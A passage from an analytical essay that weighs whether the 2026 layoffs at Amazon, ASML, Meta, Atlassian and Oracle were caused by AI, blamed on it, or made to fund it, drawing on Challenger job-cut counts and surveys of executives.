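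- In October it cut jobs mainly in the division that runs its shopping website, reportedly fewer than 1,000, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*. Customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering were among the teams that lost people, as Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reported.
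- On 1 December it cut hundreds more. Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, put the number at fewer than 1,000. The spokesperson Brad Glasser attributed the cuts to changes in team structure that would help Amazon "move fast", in a statement quoted in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), and did not mention AI.

Critics treat the changes as a sign of bad faith. Scott Dylan, who runs a fund that invests in AI, complained in Quartz (2026) that Jassy had linked the cuts to AI and then taken it back. But Jassy's June email was a forecast for the next few years, and his October remark was about that month. He could have believed both, and his words "not right now at least" suggest that he did.

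Jassy's denial that the cuts were about money is harder to accept, because even a profitable company can want to save money. Amazon was performing well, with revenue of $180 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 12% from a year earlier, and operating income of $17.4 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. But *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) noted that the company was cutting costs elsewhere while it increased its spending on AI, and that Jassy had pursued savings aggressively since he took over in 2021.

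Amazon's case supports the first step of the sceptics' argument, because its chief executive came close to admitting that the company had too many people. It weakens the third step, because Amazon did not use AI as a cover for this, even though it sells AI services and would have gained from claiming that they worked. Its largest layoffs were therefore not AI washing under the narrow definition.

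Amazon may have played down AI's part. It told the Daily Herald that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", which implies that it was behind some of them. If the vast majority means 90%, AI would account for about 3,000 of the 30,000 job cuts, three-quarters of Block's total. The customer service and engineering teams that lost people in October 2026 also do the kinds of work AI tools do best, though Amazon gave no sign that AI had taken over their jobs.

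A company could have good reasons for such reticence. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses. Blaming layoffs on AI pleases investors but may alarm customers and remaining employees, so executives have to decide whose reaction matters most.

### ASML gave the same reason without the AI

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced computer chips. In late January 2026 it announced 1,700 job cuts. Its sales had risen 16% in 2025 and its gross profit 19%, and it called the timing "a moment of strength". Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, did not blame AI but said that the company had built up inefficient layers and wanted to make sure that "engineers can be engineers again", as Zillman reported.

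Dylan praised this in Quartz as rare honesty and contrasted it with companies that attribute their layoffs to AI. The comparison supports the first step of the sceptics' argument. A large and growing technology company decided to remove layers of management in the same month as Amazon, so an executive did not need AI to justify a cut at that time.

ASML is less useful as evidence that other companies were dishonest. Investors already saw it as one of the main winners from the AI boom, because chipmakers need its machines, so it had little to gain from the message Kinder describes. Atlassian and Autodesk had to persuade investors that AI would not ruin them, so Dassen may have been less tempted than their executives. His explanation was also almost the same as Galetti's, which makes it hard to call ASML honest and Amazon evasive.

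### What a motive to exaggerate can prove

An executive may have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI and still be right, just as a salesperson who earns commission may be selling a good car. The third step therefore cannot by itself show that the explanation is false.

The motive does make the explanation less informative, and a little probability shows by how much. Let *p* be the chance that AI was the main cause of a layoff, as judged before the company explains it. Let *a* be the chance that the company names AI if AI was the main cause, and *b* the chance that it names AI if something else was. Once the company has named AI, the chance that AI really was the main cause is

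*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose that *p* is 20% and *a* is 90%. If companies with other reasons rarely name AI, so that *b* is 10%, an announcement that names AI raises the chance that AI caused the layoffs from 20% to 69%. If AI is such an attractive excuse that *b* is 60%, the chance rises only to 27%. These figures are invented, but in general an announcement that names AI is weaker evidence when AI is a more tempting excuse.

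However, the chance falls below the original 20% only if *b* is larger than *a*, that is, if companies with other reasons name AI more often than companies that really are replacing people. So sceptics can ignore an executive's claim that AI caused the layoffs, but they cannot count it as evidence of a pretext. To show a pretext, they need evidence about what the company's AI could do, and what they have is mostly Forrester's conversations and a few surveys.

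Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, told Quartz that AI gives executives a reason for layoffs that is "difficult to disprove" because its real effects are so complex. An honest executive would also find it hard to prove that AI was the reason. Schloetzer suggests that companies break down their cuts by cause. In his example, a company eliminating 500 positions would attribute about 150 to the automation of particular back-office functions and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. He thinks that investors can handle the complexity and that executives know the real reasons. Neither Block nor Amazon has publicly broken down its cuts this way.

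### Why the cuts came in 2026 and not in 2023

The hiring boom ended in 2022, and companies made large cuts that winter to correct for over-hiring. If they still had too many people in 2026, those who blame over-hiring for that year's layoffs need to explain why the companies waited.

One answer is that the first correction was too small. Jassy had overseen at least 57,000 corporate layoffs by January 2026, according to CRN, so at least 27,000 came before October 2025 and about 30,000 after. If all these people were left over from the boom, Amazon kept about half its surplus for almost three years. Jassy's account makes this apparent carelessness more believable. He said a company can weaken its employees' authority "without realizing it". Extra layers of management are also harder to notice than an extra warehouse. He began his campaign against them only in 2024, which helps explain why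 the cuts came so late.

Gimbel also lists other explanations. Tariffs and policy uncertainty became much worse in 2025, so their timing roughly fits. Interest rates fit badly, because the Federal Reserve stopped raising them in July 2023. None of these pressures explains well why software companies in particular made such deep cuts.

The fall in software shares explains the timing better. The Irish Times reported that many of the companies making layoffs were software companies whose shares had fallen sharply in 2026 and which were trying to move towards AI. This pressure gave them an urgent reason to cut costs that they did not have in 2023. But investors' fear of AI drove the sell-off. If a company would otherwise have kept its staff, then AI did cause its layoffs, even though it took over none of their work. This explanation is consistent with the sceptics' claim that the companies were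 not automating jobs, but not with the claim that the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

Sceptics could also argue that AI gave companies a new excuse. In early 2023 an executive could admit to over-hiring without much embarrassment, since so many others were doing the same. Three years later, the same admission would also mean admitting to having left the problem alone. By then AI had become a plausible explanation, so companies that had put off cuts could make them without looking incompetent. This would explain the timing of the cuts at Block, but not at Amazon, which made the largest cuts and did not blame AI.

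Lisa Simon, the chief economist of the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, told The Irish Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because people could do "a little bit more with less", but that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible. A company needs much smaller gains to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss 40% of its staff. Her distinction is weaker for small layoffs. A company that can manage without replacing the 5% of employees who leave each year could also dismiss 5% of its staff if it wanted to shrink faster.

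## The case that companies cut jobs to pay for AI or in expectation of it

AI could have caused the layoffs even if few companies had AI that could do the work of the people they dismissed. A company may cut jobs to free up money for chips and data centres, or because it expects AI to be able to do the work soon.

Many companies have both motives. The pressure to cut jobs to pay for AI depends on how much a company spends on it, but a company might cut jobs because of what it expects the tools to do even if they were free. So when a company's AI spending rises while its tools disappoint, the need to pay for AI should become a stronger motive and expectations about the tools a weaker one, which is roughly what happened at Meta in 2026.

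### Meta's layoffs

On 13 March Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its nearly 79,000 employees. Their anonymous sources said Meta wanted to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and prepare for the efficiency that AI-assisted workers would bring. A Meta spokesman called the story "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". Meta had already made smaller cuts that year in sales, recruiting and Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and hardware division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026).

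The company confirmed a layoff half that size on 23 April. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff in a memo that Meta would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes her as writing that this would make the company more efficient and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making". Fortune (2026) took that to refer to AI spending.

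Six days later Meta (2026) raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Meta attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices. Fortune (2026) reported that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, also told analysts that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs".

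Zuckerberg told a staff meeting on 30 April that Meta had "two major cost centres", "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that spending more on one left less for the other. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* also quotes him as saying that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs". Paul, covering the meeting for Reuters, reported that Zuckerberg called the cuts unrelated to Meta's reorganisation around "AI native" teams.

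He could have given Dorsey's explanation instead. He had publicly claimed that output per engineer had risen 30% since early 2025. A company that cuts 10% of its staff needs about 11% more output from each remaining employee to produce as much as before, so if his figure was right and engineers were typical, AI had already made up for the cut. But he was speaking to employees, and Meta had just begun recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. Telling them that AI was replacing them would have angered them.

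Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff in a memo that Meta would also move 7,000 people to new AI work and remove some managerial roles. She wrote that many parts of the company could now run with "smaller teams of pods/cohorts" (The Star, *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document*, 2026). Together the layoffs and transfers affected about 15,000 people, nearly a fifth of the staff.

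### The plan to shrink teams by 60%

In August Katie Paul of Reuters reported that Meta's May layoffs had started as part of a larger plan. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), executives devised Project OT (Organisation Transformation) at a retreat in January. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee it. The executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in one wave in May and another in November. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier.

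Meta confirmed the project but said that the 60% applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that the exercise excluded several major units. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* adds that the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of dismissing them. So it would be wrong to say that Meta planned to dismiss 60% of its employees. Gergely Orosz guesses in *The Pulse*, his newsletter for software engineers, that it planned to lay off 30% to 40%.

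To maintain its output, a team that loses 60% of its people needs 2.5 times as much from each person who remains. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* relays Meta's internal figures from the Reuters investigation. Code changes to internal systems had risen 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36%, far below what a 60% cut would require. If headcount was steady, output per person also rose 36%, which would let a team shrink by about 26%. Even that estimate is generous, because major technical and security incidents had risen 40% and the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%.

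On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Paul could not establish why. By then employees were in open revolt, the AI agents were falling short of expectations and some investors were asking what the AI spending had achieved. In July Zuckerberg told staff that the development of agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected".

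Meanwhile, Meta raised the low end of its capital expenditure forecast to $130 billion in July and, as EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026) reported, to $135 billion in October. If Meta had planned the November layoffs mainly to pay for AI, it had more reason than before to go ahead with them. Its decision to cancel them suggests that this second wave was planned mostly in expectation of what AI would be able to do, and that it lost its justification when the tools disappointed. This inference isn't certain, since an angry workforce is a reason to cancel any layoff.

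The evidence on the May layoffs is more mixed. Zuckerberg gave money as the reason, and Meta went ahead with them despite the weak results from its agents. But the layoffs and the new team structure were one project in the January plan, so it is hard to believe they were unrelated by April.

### What the layoffs could pay for

Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that the May cuts would save Meta roughly $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. This saving is presumably annual, because it works out to $375,000 for each of the 8,000 people laid off, close to Meta's median pay of $388,200. It equals just over 2% of the capital expenditure Meta was forecasting at the time.

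Even the larger cut would have covered only a small share of Meta's capital expenditure. In the March note that Roytburg quotes, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein estimated that dismissing 20% of the staff would save $2–4 billion in 2026 and $5–8 billion in 2027. He expected Meta to spend the savings on AI infrastructure instead of returning them to shareholders, but the 2027 savings would equal only 3% to 6% of the capital expenditure forecast for 2026.

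Meta has found much more money elsewhere. The table uses the estimates above and figures from the company's results.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly saving from the May layoffs | about $3 billion |
| Saving in 2027 from a 20% cut | $5–8 billion |
| Share buybacks in the first half of 2025 (none in the first half of 2026) | $22.9 billion |
| New long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026 | $24.9 billion |
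| Rise in capital expenditure from 2025 to 2026 | at least $63 billion |

At $375,000 per employee, dismissing its entire workforce of roughly 78,000 would have saved Meta about $29 billion a year, less than half of the rise in capital expenditure. In October it was also planning a new class of non-voting shares to raise cash, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

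The layoffs saved even less in 2026. Meta (2026) spent $1.18 billion on severance in the second quarter, which is most of what it would save by not paying the laid-off employees for half a year. Part of their pay was in shares, so not all of the saving is cash.

The layoffs did not fund Meta's AI spending in any ordinary sense. Zuckerberg was right that a company can spend a given dollar only once, but he overstated how much Meta had to choose between jobs and AI. Meta made a net profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter, though a large tax benefit inflated it. Reality Labs, which was not one of the two cost centres he named, lost $8.6 billion in the first half of the year.

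A better version of the argument concerns profit instead of cash. Accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years the company uses it, as a yearly charge called depreciation, while salaries mostly reduce profit at once. Meta had told investors that its operating income for 2026 would exceed that of 2025, and depreciation was making this harder. Depreciation rose to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Half a year's savings from the layoffs, about $1.5 billion, would cover over a third of that increase, and savings at the rate Shmulik expected from a 20% cut would cover most of it. On this reading, Gale's word "offset" was fairly accurate, because salary savings can offset the yearly charge for AI equipment even though they can't pay for much of the equipment itself.

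Cash was also tighter by the summer. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its business after capital expenditure, fell to $784 million in the second quarter from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Savings of $3 billion a year, or $750 million a quarter, would nearly double that. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital expenditure in the third quarter was again almost twice as high as a year earlier.

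Defenders of the funding explanation can also reply that the layoffs were meant to show investors that management is disciplined about costs. Investors cannot yet tell whether $135 billion of AI spending will pay off, but they can see whether management is willing to make unpopular cuts. The layoffs could therefore reassure them even if the savings were small compared with the AI spending.

That is a plausible motive, but less than a week after Gale's memo Meta weakened the signal by adding $10 billion to its spending forecast, over three times what the layoffs would save in a year. Its shares fell 9% in after-hours trading. This explanation also supports much of the sceptics' case, since they had said all along that companies were trying to impress investors. The remaining disagreement is about whether Meta would have cut the jobs without AI. It would probably have cut far fewer, because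 its revenue was growing by a third, it had increased its headcount by 6% in 2025, and it still had 6,000 jobs to fill when Gale wrote her memo.

In the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter suggest that Meta might instead have been blaming AI for cuts that came from an older failure. Meta was closing its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, and Reality Labs had employed 15,000 people in January. This could explain some of the job cuts. But engineering and product teams were hit hardest in May, according to IBTimes UK, and Meta kept moving engineers from other products into AI work.

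Those transfers may matter as much as the layoffs. If the 7,000 people who moved to AI work cost the same $375,000 each, Meta shifted $2.6 billion a year in labour costs to AI without dismissing them. Some of them produced training data, which may have been a poor use of experienced engineers. Orosz spoke to teams that struggled after losing people who knew their systems well.

### Atlassian's memo

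Atlassian makes software that teams use to plan and track their work. In March its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff that he was cutting about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of the workforce, "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to improve the company's finances. News reports often quoted the sentence only as far as "AI". In the full memo, published by Atlassian (2026), he says the savings would also pay for selling to large organisations and help Atlassian make a steady profit under standard accounting rules.

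Money that Atlassian spends on AI cannot also be profit, and Cannon-Brookes did not say how much of the savings would go to each of these uses. In a later letter to shareholders, Atlassian reported that it made a profit under those rules in the last quarter of its financial year, with an operating margin of 12%, and repeated that its financial discipline let it "self-fund" AI and sales. Some of the savings have therefore probably gone to profit, although growth in its cloud business, which was already over 25% a year before the cut, may also have contributed.

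The claim that job cuts help pay for AI is more believable at Atlassian than at Meta in one respect, because Atlassian doesn't have to build data centres on Meta's scale. At an assumed $200,000 per person, cutting 1,600 jobs would save $320 million a year. That is tiny compared with Meta's capital expenditure, but it could pay for a lot of engineers and computing time at a smaller company.

The memo is also unusually direct about replacement. Cannon-Brookes asked whether AI was replacing the roles and answered that Atlassian's approach was not "AI replaces people", but he conceded that "it would be disingenuous to pretend AI doesn't change the mix of skills" the company needed, or the number of roles in certain areas. The statement about the number of roles is a limited claim of displacement, and he gave no figure for it. A change in the mix of skills affects who works at a company but not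 necessarily how many people do, since the company may dismiss one kind of specialist in order to hire another.

Cannon-Brookes had previously predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, because making technology is "not output-bound", according to The Next Web (2026). Atlassian could cut jobs now and still grow later. The same article reports that Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January in the sell-off of software companies. Cannon-Brookes acknowledged in the memo that software companies were being held to a higher standard on growth and profit, and in a video message quoted by Information Age he spoke of "staying disciplined on costs". Investors' fear of AI may have contributed more to these layoffs than Atlassian's plans for spending the savings.

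### How many jobs Oracle cut

Oracle sells business software and increasingly rents out computing power for AI. Published totals for its layoffs in 2026 range from 21,000 to 30,000. IBTimes UK reported that Oracle dismissed about 30,000 people by email in April, while The Next Web reported "up to 30,000" layoffs in March. A Financial Times article that ran in The Irish Times in August gave a total of 21,000 for the year so far.

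The lower figure, 21,000, is better supported. It is more precise, comes from a later article, and covers a longer period. If Oracle had dismissed 30,000 people in the spring, its total for the year could not have been 21,000 by August. "Up to 30,000" seems to be a ceiling from early reports that other outlets repeated without the "up to". Oracle did not respond to the Financial Times, so the company has not confirmed the lower figure either.

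The Next Web linked Oracle's cuts to a $156 billion commitment to AI infrastructure. At the same assumed $200,000 per person, dismissing 21,000 people would save $4.2 billion a year. If Oracle spread the commitment over five years, the savings would cover about 13% of each year's cost, a much larger share than Meta's layoffs could cover. The pay and the five years are assumptions, so this shows only that funding is a credible motive at Oracle.

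A former Oracle strategist, whom the Financial Times called Lindsay, suspected a different motive. She said the company had pressed its staff to use AI and was "using us to train something" that would ultimately replace them. She was in a legal dispute with Oracle, and her account doesn't establish that the replacement worked.

### Cutting before the tools are ready

An employer who expects AI to do a job by December does not have to cut the job in March, so a layoff made only in expectation of AI is harder to justify than it first appears.

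Suppose an employee costs *w* a month and brings in *v*, and AI will be able to do the job after *T* months. By dismissing the employee now instead of then, the company loses

(*v* − *w*) × *T*.

If an employee costs $30,000 a month and brings in $40,000, cutting the job nine months early loses the company $90,000. The company also risks having to hire again if the AI tools never arrive. Cutting early saves money only if the employee brings in less than they cost. But then the job was losing money even without AI, and over-hiring explains the cut better than a forecast about AI does.

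So executives who cut jobs in expectation of AI need a further reason not to wait. They might need the money immediately to pay for AI. They might prefer one large layoff to several small ones, as Dorsey did at Block. Or they might think employees won't change how they work until they have to. Riemer and Peter find this last explanation the most convincing. They argue that technology leaders believe AI will change how people build software but don't know how, so they cut staff, expect the same output and leave the remaining teams to work out how to produce it with AI.

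Riemer and Peter cite a claim by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI had made the company's engineering 10% faster. They note that this could match the cuts of around 7% to 10% at most of the companies they discuss. The figures are compatible, since a team that is 10% faster can do its old work with about 9% fewer people. However, the companies also dismissed people who were not engineers, and Google's gain is weak evidence of what Atlassian or Oracle could achieve. The pressure theory is also hard to test. If output holds up after the cuts, the pressure may have worked, or the company may have had too many people to begin with.

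A hiring freeze is usually a better response to an uncertain forecast than layoffs. The company pays no severance, keeps the people who know its systems, and can start hiring again if the forecast is wrong. Meta's 6,000 unfilled roles fit the explanation that it cut jobs in expectation of AI at least as well as its 8,000 layoffs do.

AI tools improved a lot during 2026. One engineer and a supporting team rewrote GitHub's agent software, which would have been very hard to imagine a year or two earlier. Suppose a company dismissed a team in March, when the tools couldn't do its work, and by December they could. The company's forecast was right, and it lost less than it would have if the tools had taken another year. But it still went without the team's work from March to December, and a competitor that waited until December could now make the same saving without that loss.

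Some of the damage also outlasts the gap. Orosz argues that small teams lose knowledge that only their former members had. A better model can write more code, but it can't recover what those engineers never wrote down. Orosz also argues that a healthy on-call rota (the engineers who take turns answering alerts) needs at least six people. Project OT wanted to replace product teams of 10 to 20 with pods of three to five.

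Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what the executives knew when they made it. Meta's executives had some evidence from pilot projects and from studying start-ups in Asia that organised themselves around AI. But Orosz points out that a start-up that has always been small never had to dismiss most of a team and then keep its old systems running. In July Zuckerberg said he still expected agents to bring benefits within three to six months. That period runs until January 2027, so his revised forecast could still come true.

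Whether a company was honest about a cut does not depend on whether its bet on AI pays off. "AI-driven" can mean that AI already does the work or that the company expects it to, and listeners will usually assume the first if an executive doesn't specify. If an executive claimed in March that AI was doing work it could not yet do, the claim was false, even if the tools could do that work by December. Likewise, an executive who said plainly that the cut rested on a forecast was honest even if the forecast proved wrong.

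Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer, suggests a stricter rule in LeadDev. She thinks a company citing AI should be able to point to concrete changes in its organisation that came from using it. Most layoffs made in expectation of AI would fail this test when announced. The rule seems right for a company that claims to have replaced people with AI, but too strict for one that openly describes a plan. A more useful test of a plan is whether the company acted on its forecast in ways investors could not see, such as running pilot projects and setting internal targets.

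Meta would easily pass that version, because Project OT was secret and its executives evidently believed in it. Its public account misleadingly played down AI's role, which is the opposite of AI washing. In April Zuckerberg told employees that the layoffs had nothing to do with the move to AI-native teams, although the two had been parts of one plan since January.

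## What employers report about their reasons for job cuts

Meta played down AI when it explained its layoffs, and Block may have played it up. Combining explanations from hundreds of employers doesn't remove such distortions, but it makes it possible to compare what employers tell different audiences, and the answers differ widely. In announcements to investors and the press, employers named AI as a reason for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026. When researchers surveyed executives just before the year began, only 2% said that AI already in use had led to large cuts. In New York, employers also tell the state whether automation contributed to their layoffs, and at the last published count none had said it did.

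### How Challenger counts job cuts

Most of the headline figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it totals the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warned that the count is "not an independent measure of what drove each cut".

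Challenger, Gray & Christmas sometimes blurs the difference between employers citing AI and AI causing the cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (2025), published that December, says in one sentence that employers cited AI for 6,280 cuts in November, and in the next that AI was "responsible for" 54,694 planned layoffs that year. Journalists tend to go further and report planned cuts as if they had already happened. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, wrote that "more than 75,000 jobs were shed" in November 2026, although the figure counts announced cuts, some of which will take years to carry out.

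Several of the firm's categories overlap. Through November 2025, employers attributed 245,086 cuts to market and economic conditions, 178,531 to closing a store, unit or department, 128,255 to restructuring and 7,908 to tariffs. "Closing" and "restructuring" describe what an employer is doing, not why. If a company shuts a support department because a chatbot now answers the questions, the firm could count the cuts under closing, restructuring or AI, depending on how the company worded its press release.

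Each job cut also seems to be counted under only one reason. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) adds the November cuts for AI to those for economic conditions and gets 61% of the month's total, which is valid only if no job is counted under both. Yet many employers give several reasons. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) named AI "among the reasons" for its plan, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. Listing all of such a company's cuts under one reason either overstates AI's part, if that reason is AI, or leaves it out.

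The count omits some of AI's effects on jobs. Meta's decision to leave 6,000 roles unfilled presumably added nothing to the total because it was not a job cut. The same applies when a company stops replacing people who leave. The figures could therefore understate AI's effect on jobs even if they exaggerate its role in layoffs.

### The AI figures for 2026

Employers first cited AI as a reason for job cuts in Challenger's count in 2023. They attributed 16,989 cuts to it in 2023 and 2024 combined, 54,836 in 2025, and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. The 2026 figure is 21% of the 692,510 total cuts that Blumenfeld (2026) reports for those months in *Challenger Report*.

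The 2026 cuts came in bursts. The figures for August to October below are what remains after subtracting the other periods from the total.

| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

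In October employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, fewer than Atlassian alone had made in March. In November the number was more than 16 times as high. AI tools did not get worse over the summer and recover in November, so changes in what they could do can't explain these swings. The monthly figure depends mostly on whether a few large employers announced cuts that month. AI could still be displacing workers, since a company may use gradually improving tools for a year and then cut jobs all at once. But any single month's figure, including November's, is of very little use as evidence.

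November was unusual mainly for the kinds of employers that cited AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said they were "consumer product makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, the most on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Technology companies announced 6,949, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

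One company, P&G, may account for most of the burst. It plans to shrink its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. P&G is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 in November from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts are P&G's and Challenger attributed them all to AI, the company's plan accounts for more than half of the month's AI-attributed cuts. Many of the jobs will exist for years, and some will probably end when the people in them retire.

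The spread to companies such as P&G slightly weakens the sceptics' case. P&G doesn't sell AI or build data centres, and its investors have little reason to fear that AI will replace its products, so it has less need than a software company to sound advanced. But the AI in its plan may not be the kind in dispute. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says that P&G will make the reduction through automation, and factories and warehouses were automating work long before ChatGPT. A count of AI job cuts that includes both packing-line robots and coding agents will grow even if only one of them is spreading.

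### Why AI's share rose so much

Headline writers usually compare the 21% with the year before. Through November 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced cuts to AI, or 4.7%. The share grew to 4.4 times its earlier size, but the number of AI-attributed cuts grew to only 2.6 times its earlier level, because total announced cuts fell by 41%.

A large part of that fall had nothing to do with companies. In 2025 Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, which removed federal workers and contractors. These cuts show nothing about how often companies blame AI, so a fair comparison leaves them out:

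54,694 / (1,170,821 − 293,753) = 54,694 / 877,068 = 6.2%.

Making a similar correction for 2026 changes little, because governments announced only 23,794 cuts for any reason.

| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI share | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| AI share without DOGE cuts (2025) or any government cuts (2026) | 6.2% | 21.3% |

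If the total had stayed at 1,170,821 in 2026, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have made up 12.2% of it. The smaller total therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from 4.7% to 20.6%. Excluding the DOGE cuts lowers the earlier total to 877,068, and the same 142,393 cuts would have made up 16.2% of that. On this basis, about 10 points of the rise come from additional AI-attributed cuts and only about 4 from the smaller total.

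It is harder to tell whether AI was causing more layoffs or employers were citing it more often, but the figures for technology companies give a hint. Human Resources Director writes that for most of 2026, technology companies were the ones citing AI when they announced layoffs. But their announced cuts for all reasons rose by only 24,914 from the year before, to 178,450, while AI-attributed cuts in all industries rose by 87,699. Unless most of that increase came from outside technology, tech companies must have cited AI instead of some other reason for tens of thousands of cuts.

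Sceptics would call this relabelling, arguing that companies were cutting jobs at nearly the same rate as before and had found AI a more appealing explanation. Defenders can answer that the reasons themselves changed. By 2026 companies may have finished correcting for the hiring boom just as AI began to make other workers unnecessary, which would keep the total fairly level while the true cause shifted. I expect there was some of both, but that is a guess.

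### What executives tell researchers

The main advantage of surveys over announcements is that executives filling in a questionnaire are not addressing shareholders, so they have less to gain from a flattering answer. But the figures commentators quote most often vary a good deal in quality, and two of them appear to contradict each other.

Harvard Business Review polled more than 1,000 executives worldwide in December 2025. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) published the results the following month in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*, over 600 of the executives had laid people off in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. The 2% figure for large cuts comes from the same poll.

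These answers support the view that most AI layoffs in 2025 were anticipatory, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 60% covers layoffs of any size and the 2% covers only large ones. An executive who laid off 5% of staff because a support chatbot worked well might not be counted in the 2%.

In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation of academic economists, published a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Rogelberg reported that nearly 90% of them said AI had had no impact on employment in the three years after the release of ChatGPT. At most a little over 10% can therefore have cut any jobs because of AI, far below the 60% in the Harvard Business Review poll, even though the two surveys cover almost the same period.

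The wording may explain part of the gap, since an executive who dismissed staff hoping to automate their work later could truthfully say that AI itself had not yet affected employment. The samples probably explain more. Executives who answer a magazine's questions about AI are likely to work at companies heavily involved with it, whereas a survey of thousands of businesses in four countries should include many that hardly use it. The NBER figure therefore deserves more weight in claims about companies in general.

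It is weaker evidence about the layoffs of 2026. The three years it covers ended in late 2025, before Block, Atlassian and Meta made their cuts and before some of the largest improvements in coding tools. It also counts executives rather than jobs, so if the 10% who saw an effect included executives at the biggest technology employers, AI could have changed a great many jobs even though the other 90% saw no effect.

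Gartner's widely quoted figure is much weaker evidence. Its guide for communications chiefs puts the share of 2025 layoffs "directly tied to AI productivity gains" at under 1%, but Gartner doesn't give its sample or method, or define "directly tied". If Gartner used a total like Challenger's, about 1.2 million for the year, 1% would be 12,000 jobs. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI that year, so more than three-quarters of those would not have been directly tied to productivity gains. Even with a published method, the figure could not show that AI caused under 1% of the cuts, because the definition would exclude layoffs made to fund AI and most layoffs made in anticipation of AI gains.

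A separate Gartner survey is more informative because its sample is known. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that it covered 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and that 80% of the companies reported workforce reductions. Those reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. If AI had taken over the work, the companies that cut staff should have kept their output while saving on wages, which would be expected to raise their returns. It may be too early for such gains to appear. In a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, 53% of chief executives said they could not yet judge the return on AI, up from 41% a year before, and 67% of companies were still mainly planning or testing it. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, which reports these figures, describes the evidence on productivity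 as mixed.

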